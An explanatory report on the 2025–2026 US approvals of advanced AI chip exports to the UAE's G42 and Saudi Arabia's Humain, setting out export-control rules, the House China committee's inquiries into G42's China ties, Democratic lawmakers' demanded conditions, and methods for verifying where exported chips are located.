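# Congressional critics of the UAE and Saudi AI chip deals and their demands

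## What did the United States agree to sell, and what say does Congress have?

In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf, the US government announced plans to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy advanced American AI chips in far larger numbers than before. The intended buyers included G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company; Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company; and American technology firms building data centres in the UAE. Some members of Congress in both parties objected because they feared that the chips, or the computing power they provide, would reach China. Democrats also objected that Emirati officials had put money into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, around the time the government was deciding on the chips. Both complaints involve Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of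 its president and the chairman of G42.

### Export licences and the AI Diffusion Rule

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a specific foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant one for AI chips. Companies use these chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, to train and run large AI models.

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, to hold back AI work that could help the Chinese military. A year later it extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries because officials feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through intermediaries (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). Diversion means passing exported chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. A Chinese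 company can also use chips over the internet without possessing them. This remote access is harder to police than diversion because no hardware crosses a border.

BIS bases many of its licence requirements on Country Groups, which sort countries by how strictly it controls exports to them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in group D:4, for countries that raise concerns over missile technology, so the licence requirement for chips applied to them.

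In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration added a limit on quantity, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. The first was the United States and eighteen allies, the second was most other countries, including both Gulf states, and the third was China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide to the rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS gave each second-tier country a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That equals roughly 50,000 high-end chips, at about 15,800 units each. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could double its quota to about 100,000 chips.

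The rule also allowed some imports outside the national quota. A buyer in the second tier could import up to 1,700 chips without a licence, and a company that met strict security requirements could import up to 320,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that companies that passed this vetting had their own allocations, separate from the country's. G42 could have applied for that status. The rule would therefore have slowed the Gulf's purchases and put conditions on them without capping them at 50,000 chips.

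Exporters never had to comply with the rule. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding it, two days before the compliance deadline. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The Washington think tank CSIS warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the caps could lead to a rival set of AI technologies led by China. It counted Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the countries whose AI ambitions depended on access to more computing power.

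The rescission was still not legally complete more than a year later. BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and had promised to formally repeal and replace it, but it had done neither by July 2026, according to the law firm Covington. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

### The May 2025 announcements

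The best-known figures for the UAE come from unnamed people who described the talks to Hawkins and colleagues while the terms could still change. The UAE would import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year to 2027. G42 would get one-fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the other 400,000. Over three full years, the total would be 1.5 million chips, including 300,000 for G42.

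Hawkins and colleagues also expressed G42's total as the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, over the life of the deal. They put this at about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. The rule's limit for vetted companies, 320,000, falls within a quarter of that range (250,000 to 375,000), so they seem to have assumed that G42 would have passed the vetting. G42's share alone would have been 20 to 30 times the basic quota for the whole country.

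The two governments announced that they had agreed on a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, starting with one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first part is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to G42's release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, carried by AAP. In return, the UAE promised to match its spending at home with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. It had already pledged in March 2025 to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure.

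The reported numbers for Saudi Arabia were smaller and less definite. A New York Times report from the week of the trip, *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*, said the Saudi government and Humain would get "tens of thousands" of chips, with technical support from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips in a first phase and several hundred thousand chips over five years. Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund backs, aims to build 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. No American official had licensed chips on that scale. Semafor also reported that Saudi Arabia had warmer relations with Chinese firms than the UAE did, citing a deal for Lenovo to make servers in the kingdom.

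The administration argued for both deals on the grounds that the Gulf would build whether or not the United States supplied the technology. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, met Sheikh Tahnoon before the trip and wrote afterwards that China was "catching up fast" and that the country quickest to build a network of partners would win. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a Georgetown University study, finds that both partnerships aim to tie the two countries' infrastructure to American suppliers instead of Chinese ones.

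### What the Commerce Department approved in November 2025

Announcing a partnership does not authorize chip exports, and G42 and Humain received approval only six months later. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that both companies were receiving approvals to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the companies share that limit. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported it as 35,000 each, or 70,000 in total. The word "equivalent" suggests that Commerce was counting computing power, so a company could buy a different number of another model.

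G42's approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips it was expected to receive in a single year, according to the May reports. Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them in its statement. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements and would monitor compliance. In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online.

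### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, and it works in this order:

1. BIS took the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and out of D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. Exporters gained the use of more licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying each time. Restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes also ended.
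2. BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside India, South Korea and a number of European states. Membership normally opens an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, for certain military, satellite and dual-use goods. In the UAE only the government and companies on an approved list may use it.
3. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. It had to do so expressly, because it was enforcing that requirement by Country Group and the move to A:5 would otherwise have ended it.
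4. BIS then exempted named recipients from the chip requirement: Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and Core42, its cloud and data-centre arm; and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. The government exemption does not extend to state-owned corporations or contractors.
5. BIS said it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investment firm with ties to Sheikh Tahnoon. MGX still needs the licences.
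6. BIS set the exemption for G42 and Core42 to expire on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list.

BIS kept requiring licences for exports to the UAE by relying on a worldwide licence requirement that the Diffusion Rule had added to the regulations. The requirement was still there because nobody had formally repealed it.

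Under the July rule, exporters can sell chips to the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Many people wrongly thought the rule exempted all chip sales to the UAE. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE". That is legally correct but understates the commercial effect, because the list includes G42 and the largest American cloud companies. These were the intended buyers in the May 2025 deal and are likely to place most of the orders.

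Being on the list also does not lift the separate controls on who uses the chips and for what, Covington notes. A shipment still needs a licence if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese parties for military-intelligence purposes or for weapons of mass destruction.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign in the 2026 war with Iran. BIS also cited Emirati commitments to prevent diversion and to invest in American AI infrastructure. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) likewise connected the decision to the UAE's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy. The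 war may explain the timing, but the chip exemptions carry out a deal that the two governments signed a year before the war.

BIS did not define what it would mean for G42 to "become" a US company. On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, a TNW article relaying the report, says another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. It already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, so the talks were about control of the company.

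Saudi Arabia got no comparable arrangement in July and stayed in Country Group D:4, so Humain and other Saudi buyers still needed licences for advanced chips. Morgan Lewis expects Washington to use the Emirati arrangement as the template if it offers similar terms to other Gulf states.

### What Congress can do about it

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress before a large arms sale and then, in most cases, wait 30 days. Members can use that time to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, which blocks the sale if it becomes law. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers passed three such resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. Congress's power to block a sale is therefore weak even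 for weapons, but members do learn from the notice what the government is selling before the goods leave.

BIS licenses chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs goods with both civilian and military uses. The law has no general procedure for notifying Congress of a chip licence in advance and letting it vote. It does require advance notice to Congress of certain exports to governments that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is on that list. Under the July rule, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days of a request whether to add a company to the exempt list, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The 2018 law also let BIS issue the rule without the usual public comment period, and the rule took effect the day BIS released it.

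Congress can change the law, for instance through the defence bill it passes every year. It can also try to overturn a published regulation under the Congressional Review Act, but not an individual licence. Both routes need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Without passing a law, a committee can hold hearings and demand documents by subpoena, a legal order. The majority party controls subpoenas, and Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so a Democratic ranking member, the committee's senior minority member, could not issue one alone. Unusually, the 2018 law requires Commerce to make licensing information available to a committee with jurisdiction when either its chair or its ranking member asks. Members may not disclose confidential information from those files unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. A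 ranking member whose request goes unanswered has no quick way to enforce it.

That leaves the minority with letters, questions at hearings and staff reports. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee published a report on the Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial. A minority can compile such a report from public records and material people provide voluntarily.

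## What did the House China committee find about G42, and what did it ask for?

Republicans also raised their doubts about G42 mostly through letters, although as the House majority they could have issued subpoenas. Most of the letters came from the House select committee on competition with China (the House China committee), which can investigate and recommend policy but cannot write legislation. Its first chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, took up G42 in January 2024. John Moolenaar of Michigan succeeded him that spring and continued to pursue the issue.

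### The intelligence warnings of 2023

Gallagher was following up a November 2023 New York Times report, Mazzetti and Wong's *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant’s Ties to China*. According to the report, the CIA and other agencies had warned about G42's work with large Chinese companies, including Huawei, the telecoms firm under US sanctions. Officials feared that American technology would pass through G42 to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House that June, and American officials had mentioned possible sanctions on G42.

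The most serious claims came from officials, some of them anonymous, describing classified reports. Two officials said intelligence agencies had warned that G42's dealings with Chinese firms could give Beijing the genetic data of millions of Americans. The CIA had also written a profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, but Mazzetti and Wong could not establish what it concluded. They noted that intelligence agencies struggle to tell whether a foreign company doing business in China also has links to the Chinese military or security services.

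G42's commercial ties to Chinese companies were public. In 2020 it worked with the Chinese genetics firm BGI to distribute Covid tests, and with the drug company Sinopharm on a vaccine trial. A G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, told the Times that the company was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". Gordon (2023) reported in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* that Peng confirmed he had given up his American citizenship for an Emirati one. Peng said G42 protected its partners' data but admitted that it lost "that type of control" once data or models reached its customers.

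A week later, Peng said G42 would phase out Huawei equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times (quoted in Confino, 2023).

### Gallagher's letter to the Commerce Department

Gallagher wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024, and the House Select Committee on China (2024) released the letter six days later. He asked her department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. Foreign companies and organisations on this BIS list cannot receive American goods or technology covered by export controls without a licence. Advanced chips for the UAE already needed a licence, so a listing would mainly have extended the requirement to the other hardware and software G42 bought from American firms.

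Gallagher's central charge was that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. His evidence was less direct. He wrote that Peng ran or was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported the Chinese military and whose technology had both civilian and military uses. His main example was Pegasus, a company Peng had helped lead, which belonged to the Emirati spyware maker DarkMatter. Pegasus had a subsidiary in Beijing with Peng as executive director. Gallagher's source for the directorship was The Wire China, a news magazine, which had found it through a corporate data service. The magazine also reported that Pegasus signed an agreement with Huawei two years after opening the subsidiary, but it could not determine what the subsidiary did. The directorship and the agreement are documented, but they do not show support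 for the Chinese military.

Gallagher wrote that G42 had "active relationships" with Huawei and BGI. BIS had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023 because it feared their genetic data would help the Chinese government with surveillance. Gallagher argued that G42's computing power could help BGI analyse data it had collected from Americans, and that Huawei could get around export controls by using G42's hardware or cloud services. He did not cite a case in which G42 had passed American technology to either company.

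Gallagher, the committee's chairman, also asked BIS to investigate whether G42 and Peng were using ties with American and Emirati universities to transfer technology illegally. The committee's public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), said a scientist linked to G42 had stolen American military-funded research. Gallagher's letter said only that the scientist did Pentagon-funded work at a Californian university while enrolled in a Chinese government talent programme, and later set up a laboratory in Beijing.

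Most of his footnotes cite news reports, including Mazzetti and Wong's, and one cites a Georgetown University study. For the claims about Peng's network he relied on "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he did not identify, so outsiders cannot check them.

Gallagher gave Raimondo until 2 February to explain any decision not to list G42 or its affiliates. Commerce had already been negotiating with G42 and did not list it. Bloomberg (2024) later reported that G42 had secretly agreed with the Biden administration in 2023 to turn away from China.

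### G42's denial and its Chinese holdings

G42 rejected the allegations on 11 January in its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which "categorically" denied links to the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex" and called partnerships with Chinese firms standard practice among global technology companies. It also said that since 2022 G42's strategy in advanced technology had been not to engage with Chinese companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report, cited by Mazzetti and Wong, that G42 bought $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, in early 2023. G42 also still had Huawei equipment to phase out in December 2023.

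In February 2024 G42's investment arm, 42XFund, said it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. Two people who knew about the sales said the fund had sold the ByteDance shares. Gallagher said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", as Export Compliance Daily reported in *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

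The committee later noted that G42 had announced a break with some Chinese entities "following" its inquiry. The inquiry may have helped, but Peng had announced the move away from Huawei a month before Gallagher wrote, and the administration had been pressing G42 since at least the previous June.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, had taken over management of 42XFund. People familiar with the matter said the fund had stakes in units of Chinese companies including ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate belonged to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chaired. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owned most of the conglomerate and was also G42's parent company. On this account, the sheikh still controlled the Chinese holdings after they left G42.

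The February statement and the July report conflict, unless "divested" meant moving the holdings to another of the sheikh's companies. G42 referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, which did not respond. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear what G42 had promised to do with the assets, so nobody outside the talks can say whether it broke that promise.

### Microsoft's investment and the request for a briefing

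Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the agreement included a binding security framework developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, according to The Jerusalem Post. G42 promised to stop using Chinese equipment and follow new safeguards in return for Microsoft's technology, Politico reported in *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024). Microsoft pledged to wind down G42's investments in China, the committee wrote in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024).

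In the first of the deal's two phases, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second would involve export-restricted chips and model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, according to a Reuters story in The Japan Times (2024). Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware, so losing them could matter as much as losing the chips.

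Politico reported that members of Congress learned about the possible chip transfers in briefings from Microsoft and Commerce. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee and later Trump's secretary of state, said he had "serious concerns" that Commerce was not adequately protecting advanced technology, according to The Circuit (2024).

On 10 July 2024 Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Sullivan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published the letter, in which they made two requests:

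- The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the US intelligence agencies, should assess G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, military and state, and the risk that the partnership would pass technology to China. The two committees wanted the results before G42 received any technology, services or research.
- Before approving phase two, officials should brief the committees on the underlying intelligence and on the safeguards for American technology.

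The chairmen wanted "significantly more robust" safeguards in the deal's second phase, but did not ask Sullivan to stop it. They described "numerous productive conversations" with Microsoft and said they supported working with American companies to strengthen the US lead in AI. The letter's most serious claim, for which they gave no source, was that G42 and its affiliates had active ties to entities working to evade American sanctions and export controls.

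Bloomberg (2024) reported that month that officials had already been slow to decide on chip licences for the Gulf. By early January 2025 they had approved exports of advanced chips to the UAE under the Microsoft deal, according to Axios (2025). It is unclear whether the two committees received the assessment or the briefing before the approval, and a classified briefing may not have left a public record. If officials did brief them, the briefing did not satisfy Moolenaar or the China committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, who wrote in January that they still had "serious concerns" about the deal.

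In the same letter, they urged Commerce to deny advanced chips to any country that hosts a Chinese military base, a condition that could have affected the UAE. Mazzetti and Wong reported that early in the Biden administration, American officials confronted the Emiratis with satellite images that the Americans said showed China building a base in the UAE. Emirati officials insisted it was a commercial port, and the Americans said work had stopped.

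The CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether the United States could trust G42, according to the Jerusalem Post, which was relaying a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026. Gannon also conveyed Washington's expectations to the Emiratis. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, another account of the Journal's report. The operation helped ease official suspicion, but the CIA has not published its findings. Gannon has since left the agency and helps connect American companies with Emirati officials.

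### Moolenaar's terms for the 2025 deal

When Trump announced the Gulf agreements in May 2025, Moolenaar wrote on X that such deals "require scrutiny and verifiable guardrails", The Cipher Brief reported. He noted that his committee had raised concerns about G42 the year before, and said safeguards had to be in place "before more agreements move forward", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025).

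Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered the critics by saying the agreement contained "strong security guarantees". A White House spokeswoman said the UAE had committed to align its national security rules further with America's and to prevent diversion. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at CSIS, told The Cipher Brief the specifics were still "a little vague". She had visited one Emirati data centre and thought its security controls were robust in many ways, but she doubted that Washington could easily recover chips once they had left.

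Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's latest systems weighs nearly two tons. The weight makes smuggling harder but doesn't prevent remote access. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered remote access more worrying than smuggling because a Chinese customer could rent computing power through a shell company.

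Moolenaar explained what he meant by guardrails in a letter to Lutnick on 27 June, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He praised the UAE deal, supported going ahead with it, and made eight recommendations. The ones closest to his worries about G42 were to keep Chinese chips and equipment out of advanced AI data centres that used American technology, and to bar Chinese companies and citizens from using those centres in person or remotely. He also wanted chip makers to report where their chips were.

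Other recommendations would have limited how much computing power the Gulf could host even if none of it reached China. No country without a defence treaty with the United States should have more than 10% of the world's computing power for training the most advanced models, and no large American cloud company should put more than 49% of its advanced capacity abroad. He wanted all training of such models to take place in the United States, with their weights under American control. He also objected to setting limits by number of chips, because under the reported allowance of 500,000 a year, the UAE would get more computing power each year as chips improved.

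Moolenaar named Lunate, the firm that had received the transferred shares, and recommended restricting Emirati sovereign funds and private investors from investing in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies. This rule would have covered all of Sheikh Tahnoon's business network, so moving shares from one company to another would no longer have satisfied it.

### The missile report and the decisions that followed

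In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation in *China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said*. It said American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 provided Huawei with technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relays that two sources said G42 had supplied software to optimise the missiles' flight, but that it was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use it. The UAE may not have broken any law.

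If the account is right, G42 supplied a Chinese company with technology of military value, in addition to buying Huawei's equipment. But the allegation rests on anonymous descriptions of secret intelligence. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it "unconfirmed" but still recommended a stronger intelligence review and urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The alleged transfer predates G42's announced break with Huawei, so it is evidence about the company's past conduct and candour more than about its present security.

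By then, G42 was arguing that its controls justified granting it licences. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, published earlier that month, quoted a person who called the company's protections against diversion "gold-standard". Less than four weeks after the missile report, Commerce approved up to 35,000 chips for G42. In February 2026, the company announced a framework for controlling the American chips in its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026).

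A Democratic congresswoman later asked Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, about G42's previous ties to China. He replied that "to the best of his knowledge" they had been severed, after "very thorough due diligence", MEXC reported. The administration had already approved the sale.

The July 2026 rule then let exporters ship chips to G42 without a licence. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that this removed limits on Chinese remote access, because Commerce had imposed them as licence conditions. Moolenaar had asked for a ban on such access a year earlier but does not appear to have commented publicly on the rule. Republican objections to the November 2025 approvals are also hard to find.

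He continued to work on other issues involving China and technology. Two weeks before the rule, he was promoting a bill on Chinese use of American cloud services. Six days after it took effect, he wrote to Lutnick again, this time to oppose American purchases of Chinese memory chips.

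## What conditions did lawmakers want on the Gulf chips, and were they met?

Democratic critics wanted the United States to sell AI chips only to trusted companies, in reasonable numbers and under credible security standards. They also wanted safeguards to keep buyers from passing the technology to China or Russia. The administration has since named the buyers it trusts in the UAE, but it has not limited how many chips they can buy or published the security standards they must meet. Saudi buyers still need licences, whose conditions are also unpublished. Congress may soon require checks on exported chips everywhere, including the Gulf.

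The conditions come from two documents of May 2025. On 16 May seven Democrats, most with senior posts on intelligence, defence or foreign affairs committees, issued a joint statement, published by Senator Mark Warner's office as *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025). They offered to work with the administration on conditions. Three days later eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Elizabeth Warren and the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick and Rubio. The senators also asked for guardrails, but mainly urged the two secretaries to reconsider the deals.

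### Diversion and remote access

The seven Democrats said Trump had offered the Gulf very large numbers of chips "without credible security assurances". They feared that the chips would reach China and that Chinese users would get remote access to them. The eight senators warned that the Chinese armed forces could train AI models in Gulf data centres and use them against American troops or the United States itself. They wrote that both Gulf countries had worked with Huawei, held exercises with the Chinese military and built ties with Chinese military universities. Those links would make a transfer easier but are not evidence that one took place.

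The White House replied that the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", The Cipher Brief reported. Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute", according to Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a Washington think tank. This arrangement partly addresses the worry about G42, which was to get only a fifth of the chips. It does less to address remote access, because American cloud companies can also have Chinese customers. Eitel doubted that the agency enforcing the security rules had enough staff or money.

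The Emirati side argues that closer ties make the chips safer. Talal Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, said the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS said in the Federal Register that it has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

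A source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Lawmakers have been most concerned about intermediaries in Southeast Asia, so his admission does not implicate the Gulf buyers.

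Krishnamoorthi renewed the security objection when Commerce approved the first chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025. He called the approval "an extraordinary national security mistake" made "without guardrails or meaningful concessions" and demanded an immediate briefing (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). It is unclear whether he got one. Commerce did attach security requirements to the approval, but outsiders could not judge them without seeing them.

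### A chip shortage and data centres abroad

The eight senators also argued that filling the Gulf's orders would probably make American customers wait longer for chips, and that start-ups would suffer most. They wrote that American companies were already waiting, and cited reports that Nvidia had a backlog for its Blackwell processor until the end of 2025 and that OpenAI had run short of chips.

The severity of the shortage is disputed. In 2025 Huang told investors that "everything is sold out" and that AI start-ups were scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later qualified the remark by distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. That distinction would not help a start-up that rents its computing power. But American cloud companies were to receive most of the chips going to the UAE and could use them to serve customers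 at home, so American users would lose fewer chips than the headline total.

BIS wrote in July 2026 that its new rule would give Emirati buyers access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". The agency gave no supply figures to support this, and the rule does not give American buyers priority.

The seven Democrats also warned that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it depends on Taiwan for advanced semiconductors. This economic objection becomes stronger if American companies do run the chips in Abu Dhabi. Sacks pointed to the Emirati promise of matching investment, which he said would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as that in the UAE. BIS said in July 2026 that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitment.

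Matching investment would add capacity in the United States, but American companies could still come to rely on what they had built in the Gulf. Eitel thought this might depend on electricity, because the United States was struggling to power its own data centres. If American companies turned to the Gulf's abundant energy to train their models, the Saudis and Emiratis would gain long-term leverage. The eight senators also doubted the investment promises. They wrote that Trump had secured only a few hundred billion dollars on his trip and that news reports suggested even that figure was inflated. In August 2026, three analysts writing for Just Security still found it unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing its controls on the UAE.

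### Could China supply the Gulf instead?

The administration's main answer to these objections was that refusing to sell would help China. Sacks said the deals would "cement American technology as the global standard" before competitors could catch up. The seven Democrats replied that China could not fill the gap because it made fewer and worse chips than the deals offered. They attributed this to the restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China, which both Trump and Biden had supported.

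They gave no production figures. Lawmakers apparently still want better figures, because a House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, described below, would require the Commerce Department to assess China's AI chip output for 2026 and 2027.

The two sides were also talking about different periods, with the Democrats describing what China could make in 2025 and Sacks worrying about what it might sell later. China would not need to replace every American chip to gain customers, and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud already operate in the UAE. The American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* warns that selling chips could lead to technology transfers to China, while restricting exports could lead to Chinese dominance in the region.

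The Democrats' argument supports setting conditions on the sales more strongly than it supports refusing to sell. If no other supplier could deliver hundreds of thousands of advanced chips a year, the United States could insist on strict terms with little risk of losing the order.

### Human rights

The eight senators wanted "important guardrails on human rights" but did not say what these should be. They listed mass surveillance among the dangerous uses of powerful AI. Commerce has not published any human rights condition on the chips, either in its November 2025 statement or in the July 2026 rule.

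The July rule loosened such controls in one respect by letting Emirati government agencies use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception for some goods that BIS controls for "crime control" reasons. The United States uses those controls partly to keep policing equipment from governments that might use it for repression.

### How the published terms compare

| Condition | November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain | July 2026 rule for the UAE |
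|---|---|---|
| Trusted companies | Commerce approved both companies but did not publish its criteria | BIS exempted Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies |
| Reasonable numbers | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, either each or shared | No limit for exempt buyers |
| Credible security standards | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements", not published | No new standards for exempt buyers |
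| No onward transfer | General export controls apply; any extra conditions are unpublished | General export controls apply; other users in the UAE still need a licence |

The rule on onward transfer is the clearest of these. G42 cannot legally send the chips to China or hand them to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. BIS also confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. Exporters therefore need a licence to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai.

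The other conditions are harder to assess. BIS said it would judge applicants for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception partly on their compliance record, but it set no such test for companies that want chips without a licence. It also referred to the May 2025 agreement and to Emirati commitments without giving their terms, and it left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank. Commerce may have good reasons to keep some security details from potential attackers, but it could still publish the number of chips delivered and say who inspects them.

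### How could the government check?

An assurance that chips will stay in the Gulf is worth more if someone can verify it. The Chip Security Act would require this for advanced data-centre chips sent to any foreign country. It leaves the method to the commerce secretary, and the version offered to the House defence bill in June 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Huizenga of Michigan* (2026), lists these options:

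- **Location checks.** A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the server. A chip in Beijing would need about 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. A slow reply proves little, because network delays can also cause it.
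- **Inspections.** Auditors visit the data centre and count the chips.
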